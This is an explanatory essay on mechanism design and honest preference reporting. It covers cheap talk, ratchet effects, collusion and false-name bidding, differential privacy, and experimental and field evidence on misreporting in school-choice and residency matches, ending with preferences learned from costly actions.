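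The Flemish education ministry took the first steps towards adopting Kesten's rule in 2019. Under a decree of that year, no two students may end up with places at each other's preferred schools, and no unsuccessful students may have higher priority at each other's preferred schools. Cerrone and colleagues read the decree as requiring both efficiency and respect for priorities, but no rule can always achieve both.

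## 1982–2004: answers used against the person, collusion and false names

Boston's families could safely give their true rankings of schools under deferred acceptance because the district ran the procedure it had announced, used the lists for nothing else and accepted one list per child. The proofs for VCG payments and the median rule assume similar conditions, and also that people do not coordinate their reports.

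### A listener who is free to respond

Suppose Cara lives alone and her landlord pays for the heating. His ideal temperature is always 0.75 degrees below hers. He has announced no rule for setting the temperature, and will listen to her and then set it where he thinks best. Before she speaks, he knows only that her ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from 15 to 30 degrees. Each of them has a loss equal to the square of the difference between the actual temperature and their own ideal.

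If he took her at her word, she would ask for 0.75 degrees too much. He would expect this and subtract more, she would add more, and her exact numbers would become meaningless. Economists call such messages cheap talk, because sending them has no direct consequences and commits nobody to anything. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that a speaker in this position can credibly reveal only which range the truth lies in.

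Cara can make at most three messages credible: that her ideal is below 17 degrees, between 17 and 22, or above 22. The landlord responds by setting the heating 0.75 degrees below the middle of the range she names, at 15.25, 18.75 or 25.25. An ideal of exactly 17 is equally far from the first two temperatures, and an ideal of exactly 22 is equally far from the last two, so she never gains by naming the wrong range.

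Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the cut-offs step by step. Put the possible ideals on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *b* be the gap between what the speaker and the listener want. At each cut-off *mᵢ*, the speaker must like the responses on either side equally, which requires

*mᵢ₊₁ − mᵢ = mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁ + 4b.*

Each range is therefore longer than the one below it by 4*b*. In the flat, *b* is 1/20, so the ranges grow by 1/5. Three ranges of length *x*, *x* + 1/5 and *x* + 2/5 add up to 1 when *x* is 2/15, which puts the cut-offs at 2/15 and 7/15, or 17 and 22 degrees. Four ranges would not fit, because the increases alone add up to 6/5. If the landlord wanted the flat 3.75 degrees colder than Cara did, *b* would be 1/4 and nothing she said would be credible.

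The vagueness hurts both of them. With three messages, the average squared distance from the ideal temperature is about 3.6 for the landlord and 4.1 for Cara. Both would do better if he bound himself to set whatever temperature she asked for. She would then ask honestly, and the distance would fall to 0.56 for him and zero for her.

Without such a commitment, they may use fewer than three messages. Crawford and Sobel showed that, before Cara knows her ideal, both prefer the equilibrium with the most messages. But there is always another equilibrium in which the landlord ignores her, so she has no reason to say anything informative. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria take the form of ranges, though the theorem itself was correct.

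### Honest answers that worsen later terms

People may also hide their preferences because of how the listener will later use that information. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole describe how central planners revised a firm's incentives based on its past performance. A manager who did well one year could expect a harder target the next. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* cites workplace studies of workers who held back their output, and notes that firms often base sales quotas on past sales.

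The same thing can happen to a customer. Suppose an online shop's assistant asks Ana whether a monthly delivery is worth $10 or $20 to her, and the shop resets its prices each month. If she admits to $20, she will pay $20 in the second month. If she claims $10, she will pay $10 in both months and get $40 worth of deliveries for $20, a gain of $20. To make honesty as good for her, the shop would have to give her the first delivery free. But then a customer who valued it at $10 would claim $20, take the free delivery and cancel. As long as the shop sells to everyone in the first month, it cannot set prices that get both customers to answer honestly.

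Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, studied this problem for a worker or firm whose ability the other side does not know. The contracts are short-term, and the worker or firm can refuse the second one. They proved that when ability can take any value in a range, no first-period contract gets everyone to reveal their ability, and many with different abilities behave alike.

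An assistant whose owner also sets prices would put its user in Ana's position. Cara had no reason to mislead an assistant that served only her and showed her answer to nobody. If its owner sold her the heating, admitting how much she hates the cold could raise her bill, so she might pretend not to mind it and get worse service. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) reports that companies had already experimented with setting prices by customers' past purchases and choice of technology. This gives users a reason to be careful, though it doesn't show how many hide what they want. The shop could remove Ana's reason to mislead it by fixing both months' prices before asking, if she believed it would keep to them.

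The lack of commitment also weakens the revelation principle. If every customer were honest, the shop would learn what each would pay and charge that much, so customers have a reason to lie. Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, proved that a designer facing one person can still do as well as possible by asking for her preferences. Honesty is one of her best strategies, but she may not always use it. A customer who values the delivery at $20 might admit it only some of the time, which would leave the shop unsure whether customers who say $10 are telling the truth. With several people, this weaker result can fail. Evans and Reiche (2008), in *Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle*, showed that payments restore the result in Bester and Strausz's setting unless at least two people have private information.

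### People who misreport together

A strategyproof mechanism prevents a person from gaining by lying alone, but two people may still gain by lying together. In the earlier vote with VCG payments, Ana valued A at 60 more than B, while Ben and Cy valued B at 40 and 30 more than A. B won, Ben paid 30 and Cy paid 20. If Ben and Cy agree to claim 100 each, B still wins, but neither pays anything, because the other's report alone would make B win.

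Each man's exaggeration helps only the other, but neither would gain by breaking the agreement, because his claim does not affect his own payment. They would also get B without paying if A were worth 99 to Ana, although the group would then lose 99 to gain 70. The plan is risky because if Ana claimed 150, B would still win, but Ben and Cy would each pay 50, more than B is worth to either of them.

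Bidders in an auction may collude by understating their values. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002; published in a journal in 2004) gives an example with two items and two bidders. One bidder values the first item at 10 and the second at 9, the other values them at 9 and 10, and both value the pair at 18. If they report honestly, each gets their preferred item and pays 8. If each claims to have no use for the item the other prefers, they get the same items and pay nothing.

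A mechanism is group-strategyproof if no group can misreport to help one member without hurting another. The median rule for the flat is group-strategyproof. To make the flat warmer than 20 degrees, Ana or Ben would have to give a higher answer, and both would dislike the result. A sale is also group-strategyproof if the seller posts a fixed price and draws the buyer by lot from everyone willing to pay it. But a buyer who enters the draw under several names has a better chance of winning.

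### One person with several names

Ana offers 10 for a pair of items that Ben values at 9. If Ben bids honestly in a VCG auction, Ana wins and pays 9. But suppose he enters under two names, each bidding 9 for a different item. These bids total 18 and beat Ana's. Without the first name, Ana would win the pair, and the total reported value for the other bidders would be 10. With the first name, that total is 9, from the second name's item. The first name therefore pays the difference, 1, and so does the second by the same calculation. Ben gets both items for 2, although they are worth more to Ana.

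Ben has to know roughly what Ana will bid. If she had bid 17, each of his names would have paid 8, and he would have spent 16 on items worth 9 to him. But he needs no accomplice, and Yokoo and colleagues point out that on the internet a second identity may require only another email address.

They call a mechanism false-name-proof if nobody can do better than by reporting honestly under one name, and they proved that no such auction for several items is always efficient. The proof works with the numbers above. Suppose an auction is false-name-proof and always efficient, nobody can lose by taking part honestly, and Ana always offers 10 for the pair.

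1. Two different people each offer 9 for one item. Efficiency gives them the items. Either would still have won with any offer above 1, and a winner's own offer cannot affect the price, so each pays at most 1.
2. One person offers 9 for each item and 18 for both. Efficiency gives him both. He must pay at most 2, or he would do better to split his bid between two names.
3. Ben values each item at 4.50 and the pair at 9. Ana should win, but Ben can claim 9 for each item and get both for at most 2.

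Ben therefore gains by lying, which contradicts the assumption.

VCG auctions are safe from false names when the items are substitutes for every bidder and every bid treats them as substitutes. When items are worth more together, the seller has to accept some inefficiency to prevent false-name bidding. Selling everything as one bundle in a second-price auction is safe because a false bid can only raise the price, but bidders who want different items cannot each buy the ones they want. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) presents a false-name-proof auction that can divide the items among bidders. This auction is not always efficient, but it did better than selling a single bundle in the paper's simulations.

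People can also use false names to manipulate rules without payments. If Cara could answer under three names, the answers would be 18, 20, 25, 25 and 25, and the median would be 25, the temperature she wants. Boston's school district could match each list to an enrolled child, but an online service may have no similar check.

### Private and embarrassing answers

Someone may like the outcome of an honest report but dislike what it reveals. Nissim and Xiao, in *Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy*, point out that the price in a second-price auction discloses the runner-up's value. A bidder who wants to hide her value may bid falsely or stay away, even though an honest bid would otherwise be best for her. They also mention a medical study that asks people whether they have syphilis. If those who have it are less willing to take part, the study will underestimate how common it is.

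Differential privacy limits what an outcome can disclose about any one person. The mechanism chooses the outcome partly by chance, so that changing one report makes little difference to the probabilities. If *x* and *x′* are two sets of reports that differ only in one person's answer, then for every outcome *y*,

*P(y, given x) ≤ e^ε · P(y, given x′).*

When *ε* is 0.1, for example, one report can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.105.

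In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007), McSherry and Talwar observed that this also limits the gain from lying. If a person's values run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, a lie can raise their expected value by at most *e^ε* − 1, which is less than 2*ε* when *ε* is below 1. The mechanism is therefore approximately strategyproof without payments. If *k* people lie together, or one person reports under *k* names, the limit on the gain is about *k* times as large.

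McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism applies this idea to almost any goal. The designer gives each outcome *y* a score *q(y)* based on the reports, and the mechanism picks *y* with a probability proportional to

*exp(ε q(y) / 2Δ),*

where *Δ* is the most that one report can change any score. In the earlier Borda example, A had 8 points, B 7, C 3 and D none, and *Δ* is 3. If *ε* is 0.1, A wins 26 per cent of the time and D, which all three voters rank last, wins 23 per cent. This is little better than picking an option at random. But with 3,000 voters in the same proportions, A's lead over B is 1,000 points, and the chance that A loses is less than one in ten million. Differential privacy therefore suits large populations and is almost useless for a shared flat.

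### When lying is almost as harmless as honesty

The same limit applies to the gain from honesty. In *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010) objected that every report is approximately the best one under such a mechanism, so people who find honesty even slightly inconvenient have little reason to report honestly. Nissim and colleagues added that lying can be the better strategy for everyone, with bad results for the designer.

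Suppose a company sells software to 2,000 people who each value it at $21. It uses the exponential mechanism to choose between charging $10 and $20, scoring each price by its revenue. A customer who claims a value of $11 makes the $20 price slightly less likely, and can still buy at either price. The gain is tiny, but it exists whatever the others report. If all 2,000 customers lie this way, the company almost certainly charges $10 and earns half what it would have at $20.

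Nissim and colleagues' remedy is to sometimes use a second rule that ignores the reports when choosing the outcome but holds people to them afterwards. The company could, with a probability of 3 per cent, toss a coin to choose between the two prices and sell only to customers whose reported value is above the chosen price. A customer who claimed $11 would then miss the chance to buy at $20, which is worth $1 to her. If *ε* is 0.01, the lie costs her 1.5 cents on average under this rule and gains her at most about 1.2 cents under the original one. Honesty is now strictly best, and the company still charges $20 about 98 per cent of the time.

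They proved that this combination works for a wide range of goals, and that with *n* people the expected shortfall from the best outcome shrinks roughly in proportion to √(ln *n* / *n*). But the second rule works only when people make a further choice, such as what to buy or which school to attend, and a vote on one shared outcome involves no such choice. The designer could occasionally let a randomly drawn voter decide, but the penalty for lying would then shrink as the number of voters grew.

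None of these calculations includes the value people place on privacy itself. Nissim and Xiao describe a mechanism for a two-candidate election that takes this value into account. The mechanism adds a random number to one candidate's total before comparing the two totals. When *ε* is 0.1, this number exceeds 30 votes only about 5 per cent of the time, so it rarely changes the result of a large election that isn't close.

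For any value of the random number, if a voter's report decides the election, lying makes her preferred candidate lose, and that candidate's victory is worth 1 to her. If her report does not decide the election, lying changes nothing. Her loss of privacy is greatest when her vote affects the result, and the model assumes that this loss is at most *p* times *ε*, where *p* measures how much she cares about privacy. She therefore prefers to vote honestly whenever *pε* is less than 1. With a smaller *ε*, more of the voters who care strongly about privacy prefer to vote honestly, but the election needs more noise, so the less popular candidate wins more often.

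## 2006–2026: what people report in experiments and real matching systems

A strategyproof mechanism gives people no reason to misreport their preferences, but many do so anyway. Economists have measured how often this happens in experiments and in real matching systems, and have tested several explanations. They have also studied people who report honestly even when they would gain from lying.

### Misreporting when honesty is the best strategy

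Normally only the person who submits a ranking knows whether it is honest. In 2006, Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez avoided this problem by assigning preferences to the participants in their experiment. They had participants compete in groups of 36 for 36 places at seven schools, and told each one how much money a place at each school would earn. In one version, a first choice earned $16, a second choice $13, and so on down to $2 for the last. Anyone who wanted more money should have ranked the schools in that order.

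Under deferred acceptance, 56 to 72 per cent of participants reported their preferences truthfully, depending on how the experimenters set the payments. Under top trading cycles, which is also strategyproof, 43 to 50 per cent did, compared with 14 to 28 per cent under Boston's old rule, where people could lose a good place by being honest. The strategyproof rules made honesty much more common, but many people still misreported for no benefit. Later experiments with deferred acceptance have found truthful rates of 30 to 70 per cent, according to a review cited in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), which tests language models on the same kind of task.

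Participants in laboratory experiments have little time to learn the rules and little money at stake. American medical graduates have more reason to understand deferred acceptance, because a version of it determines their first job. In 1998 their clearinghouse switched to a version in which applicants propose, and simulations suggest that fewer than ten of its 20,000 or more applicants a year could gain by lying. Its website explains this and offers tutorials.

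Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, reports a survey of 579 students who had just submitted their rankings for the 2012 match. About 17 per cent said their list was not the true order of their preferences. Only 5 per cent said they had chosen it strategically, while 11 per cent gave other reasons, often family or location, and two people said they had made a mistake. Someone who ranks a weaker hospital first because his wife works nearby is still reporting his preferences honestly, so the 5 per cent figure is better evidence of misunderstanding than the 17 per cent. It may be too low, since people don't always admit to strategising.

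Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, tested 1,714 medical students shortly after they had submitted their real rankings in 2017. The students ranked five imaginary hospitals, and matching with one would earn them a gift card worth $50, $25, $15, $10 or $7.50, depending on the hospital. The instructions said that the procedure was the one they had just used, and linked to the clearinghouse's explanation of it. Even so, 23 per cent misreported. Most put the hospitals in the wrong order, and the others left some out. Students who said they had misreported in the real match were more likely to misreport in the experiment than those who had not (33 per cent compared with 23 per cent), which suggests that the same confusion affected both.

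In the Israeli match for graduate degrees in psychology, some misreports can be detected from the submitted lists alone. Some programmes offer places both with and without funding, and applicants rank the two separately. The funding is prestigious and unconditional, and the lists stay private, so applicants have no obvious reason to prefer an unfunded place. In *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer examined the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place at a programme that also had funded ones. On 137 of them (19.5 per cent), the applicant had ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out. This test can detect only one kind of misreport, but *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* (2020), the published version of the study, adds survey evidence that other kinds are common too.

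### What the mistakes cost

Leaving a scholarship off the list does not hurt an applicant who would not have won it. In Victoria, Australia, applicants can often apply for the same university course at full price, at about half price, or both. Artemov, Che and He (2017), in *Strategic ‘Mistakes’*, studied applicants in 2007 who still had room on their lists. They found 1,009 who had listed a full-price course but not its cheaper version, about a third of everyone who had listed any full-price course. Adding the cheaper version would have changed the result for between 14 and 201 of them, depending on how high they would have ranked it, which is unknown.

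Applicants in Victoria can revise their lists after they receive their exam results. Over time, more of them left out a cheaper course, but fewer made an omission that lost them a place. This suggests that many were dropping courses they had no chance of getting into. After Hungary's government cut the number of scholarships in some fields, mistakes of this kind in those fields more than quadrupled.

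Rees-Jones and Shorrer report that such mistakes changed the result in 2 to 8 per cent of cases in Israel and 12 to 19 per cent in Hungary. In those cases, the average loss was more than $5,000 in Israel and more than $3,000 in Hungary. Economists can therefore often ignore the mistakes when predicting who goes where, but a university that cares about its applicants probably shouldn't. In the experiment, medical students who misreported also earned less, averaging $18.20 compared with $22.80 for the others. Part of that gap arose because students with low scores in the task earned less and misreported more, but misreporters earned less at every score level.

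Even a harmless misreport makes the rankings less useful as a record of what people want. In simulations by Artemov and colleagues, estimates that treated every list as honest understated the quality of popular colleges, because many applicants had left those colleges out. The estimates improved when they were based only on the assumption that each applicant had got their favorite among the colleges that would have admitted them. Boston's superintendent had hoped that a strategyproof rule would show the district which schools families wanted, but the lists may not show this if taken at face value.

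### Reasoning through every case

People may misreport because comparing strategies case by case is hard. Li gives the example of a bidder who values an object at $40 in a sealed second-price auction and is tempted to bid $50. To see why this is a mistake, she has to consider each amount others might bid and notice that bidding $50 instead of $40 changes the result only when she wins and pays more than $40.

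She doesn't need this reasoning in an ascending auction, where the price rises until only one bidder is left, who wins at the current price. If she leaves at $30, she gets nothing, but if she is willing to stay until $40, she might win at a profit and can't lose money. Once the price reaches $41, she can't profit by staying and might lose money.

Ascending auctions and sealed-bid second-price auctions should produce the same result, because choosing a bid in a sealed auction amounts to choosing when to drop out of an ascending one. In 1987 John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin had people play one or the other 30 times. The price equalled the second-highest value, as theory predicts, in 76 per cent of the ascending auctions but at most 20 per cent of the sealed ones. Other researchers have replicated this result several times.

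In 2017 Li formalized this difference. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where a person could first depart from it, the worst result of continuing with it is at least as good as the best result of departing. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if honesty is obviously dominant for everyone. The ascending auction meets this standard, but the sealed auction doesn't, because an honest bid might win nothing while a higher bid might win at a low price.

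The same distinction applies to a queue. If people take turns to pick from what is left, each can take their favourite. If an organiser collects everyone's rankings and makes the picks for them in the same order, the rule is still strategyproof but no longer obviously strategyproof. Li tested both versions. Hassidim and colleagues found that nearly 30 per cent of the rankings submitted in advance were false, and Rees-Jones and Shorrer note that people made fewer such errors when they took turns.

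Participants can recognise an obviously strategyproof mechanism without knowing how it treats everyone else. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission used such a design to buy broadcasting rights from television stations. It offered each station a series of falling prices, and the station only had to decide whether to accept the current price or leave and keep its rights. Stations did not need to check the algorithms that set the offers, and most could not have done so.

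Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that no obviously strategyproof mechanism can guarantee a stable matching. A school district that wants to respect priorities must therefore rely on families either to reason through the cases or to trust its advice.

An obviously strategyproof mechanism can also fail to produce the intended outcome in practice. In *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) had pairs of people divide 20 units of a good. Each person had an ideal amount and earned less the further their share was from it. The rule splits the good equally unless one person wants less than 10 units and the other wants more. For example, if they want 5 and 17, they get 5 and 15. When the researchers asked people directly for their ideal amounts, pairs reached the intended split about half the time.

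An obviously strategyproof version began at 10 each and moved one unit at a time until somebody stopped it. At any single step, people made the right choice more often than in the other versions. But they had to get every step right, and a wrong step often changed the result, whereas a wrong report in the direct version was often harmless. Overall, the stepwise version did no better than the direct one. The version that did best let each person watch the other's tentative report and adjust their own before a deadline.

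### Disappointment and distrust

Some people may understand the rule but care about more than which place they get. Suppose a place at school A is worth 10 to Ana and a place at school B is worth 6. She has a 10 per cent chance at A and is certain of B. Ranking A first gives her 6.4 on average, and ranking B first gives her 6. But if getting her second choice feels like a rejection and takes 1 off its value to her, ranking A first gives her only 5.5 on average, so she does better to rank B first.

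*Report-dependent utility and strategy-proofness* (Meisner, 2021) models people who dislike rejection and enjoy getting what they ranked highest. Other economists explain misreports by loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains. Someone who expects to get A will feel a loss if she doesn't, so she may protect herself by not asking for it. In both theories the misreport isn't a mistake, because a person's value depends on what she reported or expected as well as on the outcome. The definition of strategyproofness assumes that it depends only on the outcome.

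If Ana had an even chance at A, she would put B first only if avoiding the rejection were worth more than 4 to her. The theories therefore predict that misreporting will be most common among people with poor chances, as it was in Israel and Australia. But misunderstanding could produce the same pattern. In many ordinary applications, people who aim too high can lose a realistic option, and they may bring the same caution to a procedure where it is unnecessary.

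Rees-Jones and Skowronek tested some of these explanations directly. Just before the ranking task, they asked a random half of the medical students which hospital they expected to get. If people put the expected result high on their list to avoid disappointment, this reminder should have increased misreporting, but it had no detectable effect. The test was fairly weak, because missing out on a gift card is less disappointing than missing out on a career. The researchers also randomly assigned each student a test score that affected their chances in the task. Misreporting ranged from 29 per cent in the second-lowest tenth of scores to 14 per cent in the second-highest, so poor chances seem to cause misreporting. Students who did better on reasoning puzzles also misreported less, which suggests that confusion plays a part.

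About 97 per cent of these students trusted the clearinghouse to run its procedure honestly, so there were too few doubters to show whether distrust makes people misreport. Parents in Denver and New Orleans were more suspicious. Some told interviewers that they listed only one or two schools because they thought a longer list would reveal that they could live with an unpopular one, and "the system" would then send their child there. If deferred acceptance is run as described, adding a school at the bottom of a list cannot have this effect. But the parents could not see the procedure at work, and their strategy would have made sense if officials had used the lists as they feared.

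Good advice might help people rank honestly. Medical students who had read the clearinghouse's advice on its website were about 12 percentage points more likely to do so, while advice from other students made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for other factors. But the students chose whether to visit the website, and careful people may be more likely both to read instructions and to follow them.

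### Teaching people that honesty is safe

If people misreport because they misunderstand the mechanism, a better explanation should help. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, gave each of 542 people one of five descriptions of the same mechanism. Each person then played ten rounds against three computerised opponents for four prizes, and answered 18 questions testing their understanding of strategyproofness. None of the descriptions gave advice on how to rank the prizes.

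The first group learned the steps of deferred acceptance with an interactive tool, and 76 per cent worked out a full example correctly at the first attempt. But the group scored only 56 per cent on the questions about strategyproofness, against 54 per cent in a control group that had learned almost nothing about the procedure. Evidently, people can learn how the algorithm works without understanding why they can't manipulate it.

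The most successful description used the menu test. In it, the other participants' rankings determine a set of prizes a person could get, and the person receives whichever prize in that set they ranked highest. It didn't explain how to work out the set. People who read it scored 71 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for a plain-language version of the textbook definition. Another group learned the full calculation of the set and scored 58 per cent, so the extra detail seems to have made the main idea harder to understand.

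| Description | Score on strategyproofness | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |
| Steps of deferred acceptance | 56% | 56% |
| Full calculation of the menu | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook definition | 62% | 53% |
| Short menu description | 71% | 59% |

Behaviour changed less than understanding. Gonczarowski and colleagues found that people who scored below about 75 per cent on understanding ranked the prizes honestly around half the time, whatever their exact score. Those who scored higher mostly did so 80 to 100 per cent of the time. It seems that people either grasp the idea or don't, and that partial understanding has little effect. High scorers may also have been more careful in general, so the experiment does not prove that raising everyone's score above that level would make nearly everyone honest.

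An honest ranking doesn't prove understanding either. Pablo Guillen and Róbert Veszteg (2021) tested a reversed version of deferred acceptance, in which the best strategy is to submit one's true ranking backwards. Only 16 per cent of people did so, while 68 per cent ranked honestly under the ordinary version. Many of those 68 per cent may have listed the payments from highest to lowest because it seemed natural. But the reversed version is strange, and could easily confuse someone who understands the ordinary one.

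### When a manipulable rule gets as much honesty

Kesten's efficiency-adjusted version of deferred acceptance produces more efficient matches, but people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Cerrone and colleagues compared the two rules in an experiment with 500 people. Participants competed in groups of five for five school places, knew everyone's preferences and priorities, and played 20 rounds. They ranked the schools honestly 67 per cent of the time under Kesten's rule and 44 per cent under deferred acceptance. Matches were efficient in 44 to 80 per cent of cases under Kesten's rule, depending on the version, and in 6 per cent under deferred acceptance.

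The researchers suggest that people may have reported their preferences honestly because Kesten's rule seemed too complicated to manipulate. The rule also gave most of them better places, which may have made them trust it more. Choice also seemed to matter, since 71 per cent of rankings were honest when participants could decide whether to waive their priorities, compared with 62 per cent when the waiver was compulsory.

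Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026), in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, tested matching rules on 324 parents from around Colchester in England. Groups of 18 competed for places at seven schools worth between £2 and £55, and each parent submitted one ranking. Only 26 per cent ranked all seven schools honestly under deferred acceptance, 29 per cent under Kesten's rule, and 23 per cent under a rule that ignores priorities and places people as high on their lists as possible overall. The differences were not statistically significant. Most participants had passed a quiz on the procedure, and students in the same experiment were no more honest than parents.

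In both experiments, people were no more honest under deferred acceptance, which is strategyproof, than under Kesten's rule. The results differed on whether Kesten's rule then delivered its benefits. The parents' average place on their true ranking, where 1 is the best, was 2.74 under Kesten's rule and 2.84 under deferred acceptance. Had everyone been honest, the figures would have been 2.44 and 2.72. Cerrone's participants may have done better because they had 20 rounds and full information. Parents usually rank schools once and know much less, so the parents' experiment is closer to the real situation.

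Freer and colleagues also found that people who did better on reasoning puzzles were less honest under every rule, the opposite of the pattern among medical students. Under Kesten's rule, the estimates suggest that these people also got worse places. They seem to have reasoned well enough to try misreporting, but not well enough to find a misreport that helped them.

Kesten's rule attracts no more lying than deferred acceptance, possibly because the profitable lies are hard to spot. Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill call a lie an obvious manipulation if its best possible result beats honesty's best, or its worst possible result beats honesty's worst. Boston's old rule allows obvious manipulations. A student with guaranteed priority at a decent school can secure it by ranking it first, while an honest list might leave her with something much worse. Kesten's rule doesn't allow any obvious manipulations.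 *Too smart for their own good* (Rosenfeld and Hassidim, 2020) describes how the organisers of Israel's medical internship market accepted a similar compromise, moving from a truthful rule to a more efficient one that is only "almost" truthful.

### Honesty where lying pays

Standard theory assumes that people will lie whenever they gain by it. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019) combined data from 90 experiments with more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. In a typical experiment, a person rolls a die in private and is paid more for reporting a higher number. Researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but they can compare all the reports with what chance would produce.

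On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die roll paid a dollar per spot, the average report would be about 4.1, compared with 3.5 if everyone were honest and 6 if everyone claimed a six. Raising the stakes, in some cases several hundredfold, made little difference. Abeler and colleagues concluded that people dislike both lying and looking like liars. Some participants, for instance, claimed a good number but not the best one.

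This should reassure designers of approximately strategyproof mechanisms, because even a slight dislike of lying may keep people honest if a lie can gain them only a cent or two. It is less clear that the result carries over to preferences in general. Misreporting a die roll is plainly a lie, but a parent who ranks a realistic school first instead of their favourite may see this as sensible planning, and Boston's parents' group openly gave such advice. In Chen and Sönmez's experiment, at most 28 per cent of people were honest under Boston's rule, so any dislike of lying was too weak to keep most of them honest.

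Students at Harvard Business School also misreported their preferences when they could gain from it. The school allocated courses by a draft, in which a computer picked one course per round for each student from their submitted list, reversing the order of students after each round. In 2012 Eric Budish and Estelle Cantillon compared these lists with what students had said they really wanted. Students had moved popular courses up their lists, because they could leave an unpopular favourite until later and still get it.

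In a small example, Ana and Ben take two courses each, and a lottery decides who picks first. Courses A, B, C and D are worth 10, 3, 2 and 0 to Ana, and 0, 10, 3 and 2 to Ben. If Ana picks first and both are honest, she gets A, Ben gets B and C, and she gets D. If she instead puts B at the top of her list, she gets B, Ben gets C and D, and she still gets A. This raises the total value of her courses by 3 and lowers Ben's by 8.

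The usual strategyproof alternative is to let one student choose both courses before the other chooses any. The total value to Ana and Ben is then as follows:

| Rule | Ana first | Ben first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One student takes both courses at once | 18 | 23 | 20.5 |
| Draft, both honest | 23 | 24 | 23.5 |
| Draft, Ana lists B first | 18 | 24 | 21 |

Ana's lie removes most of the draft's advantage, but the draft still does slightly better than the strategyproof rule. Budish and Cantillon found the same thing at Harvard. Strategic lists caused significant losses, but students were still better off than under the strategyproof rule, where early choosers take courses they barely want before others have chosen anything.

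In a plurality election, a supporter of a hopeless candidate may do better to vote for one of the leading candidates. Using results from a Japanese general election, Kei Kawai and Yasutora Watanabe (2013) estimated that 63 to 85 per cent of voters would do this if it helped. They also estimated that only 1.4 to 4.2 per cent of these strategic voters chose someone other than their favourite, because for most of them the favourite was also the best strategic choice. A low rate of false votes therefore doesn't show that voters are committed to honesty, since most of them may have had no reason to vote any other way.

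### How much formal incentives matter

People lied far more often under Boston's rule than under deferred acceptance in the same experiment, which supports the view that incentives matter a great deal. *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,022 participants. Letting people appeal after the match increased honest ranking under Boston's rule by about 11 percentage points, and had a larger effect there than under deferred acceptance. The Harvard students and the Japanese voters also seem to have responded to what they could gain from a false report.

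These people may have been responding to opportunities they could see, and most of them probably couldn't tell whether a rule was strategyproof. Clayton Featherstone and Muriel Niederle constructed a market in which honesty was an equilibrium even under Boston's rule, though not the best strategy against every possible set of reports. People were about as honest under that rule as under deferred acceptance. Together with the results for Kesten's rule, this suggests that a designer can sometimes get equally honest reports from a weaker guarantee. The guarantee can't be too weak, though, because people quickly find easy ways to gain by lying.

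The sceptic's argument is also only about how often people are honest, while strategyproofness protects people who aren't. None of the parents in Colchester who misreported under deferred acceptance gained by it, and most got the place they would have got by being honest. Under Kesten's rule, significantly more of the misreports changed the result, and more parents harmed themselves. A strategyproof rule also lets an organiser give everyone the same simple advice. Rees-Jones and Shorrer consider this one of its main advantages, even though some people ignore the advice. Under Kesten's rule, an organiser could truthfully say only that honesty is very likely to be best, and a suspicious parent might take that as a hint to look for exceptions.

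## 2016–2020: assistants that learn preferences from costly actions

People usually lose nothing by making a false report. An assistant can instead learn what people want by watching what they do when they have something to lose. If Cara pays for her own heating, her choice of temperature shows how much she dislikes the cold, and pretending otherwise would leave her with a higher bill or a less comfortable home. Between 2016 and 2020, computer scientists studied machines that learn this way, first from one person and then from several. Economists had been asking since the 1980s what a designer can do when lying harms the liar or lies are easy to check.

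### Lies that cost something

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied people who can tell some lies but not others. A customer in an online market, for instance, may be able to pretend she arrived later than she did, but not earlier. Green and Laffont worked out when the revelation principle still holds. It can fail if one person can pass as a second and the second can pass as a third, but the first cannot pass as the third.

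Kephart's *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (2017) extended work he published with Vincent Conitzer in 2016 on lies that are possible but costly. In his example, a seller has a crate of produce that is fresh, decent or rotten, and gains 20 if a buyer accepts it. The buyer wants fresh and decent crates but can judge only by appearance. The seller can use dyes and scents to make decent produce look fresh at a cost of 10, rotten produce look decent at a cost of 10, and rotten produce look fresh at a cost of 30.

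If the buyer accepts every crate that doesn't look rotten, the seller will spend 10 to make a rotten crate look decent. If she accepts only crates that look fresh, the seller will spend 10 to make a decent crate look fresh, but won't spend 30 to do the same for a rotten one, because selling it gains only 20. The buyer then gets exactly the crates she wants, but only because sellers disguise the decent ones. Without payments, no rule can get her the same crates while making it best for sellers to leave them undisguised. The proxy in the proof of the revelation principle would accept a decent-looking crate because its seller would have disguised it as fresh, but a seller could then spend 10 to make a rotten crate look decent and sell it.

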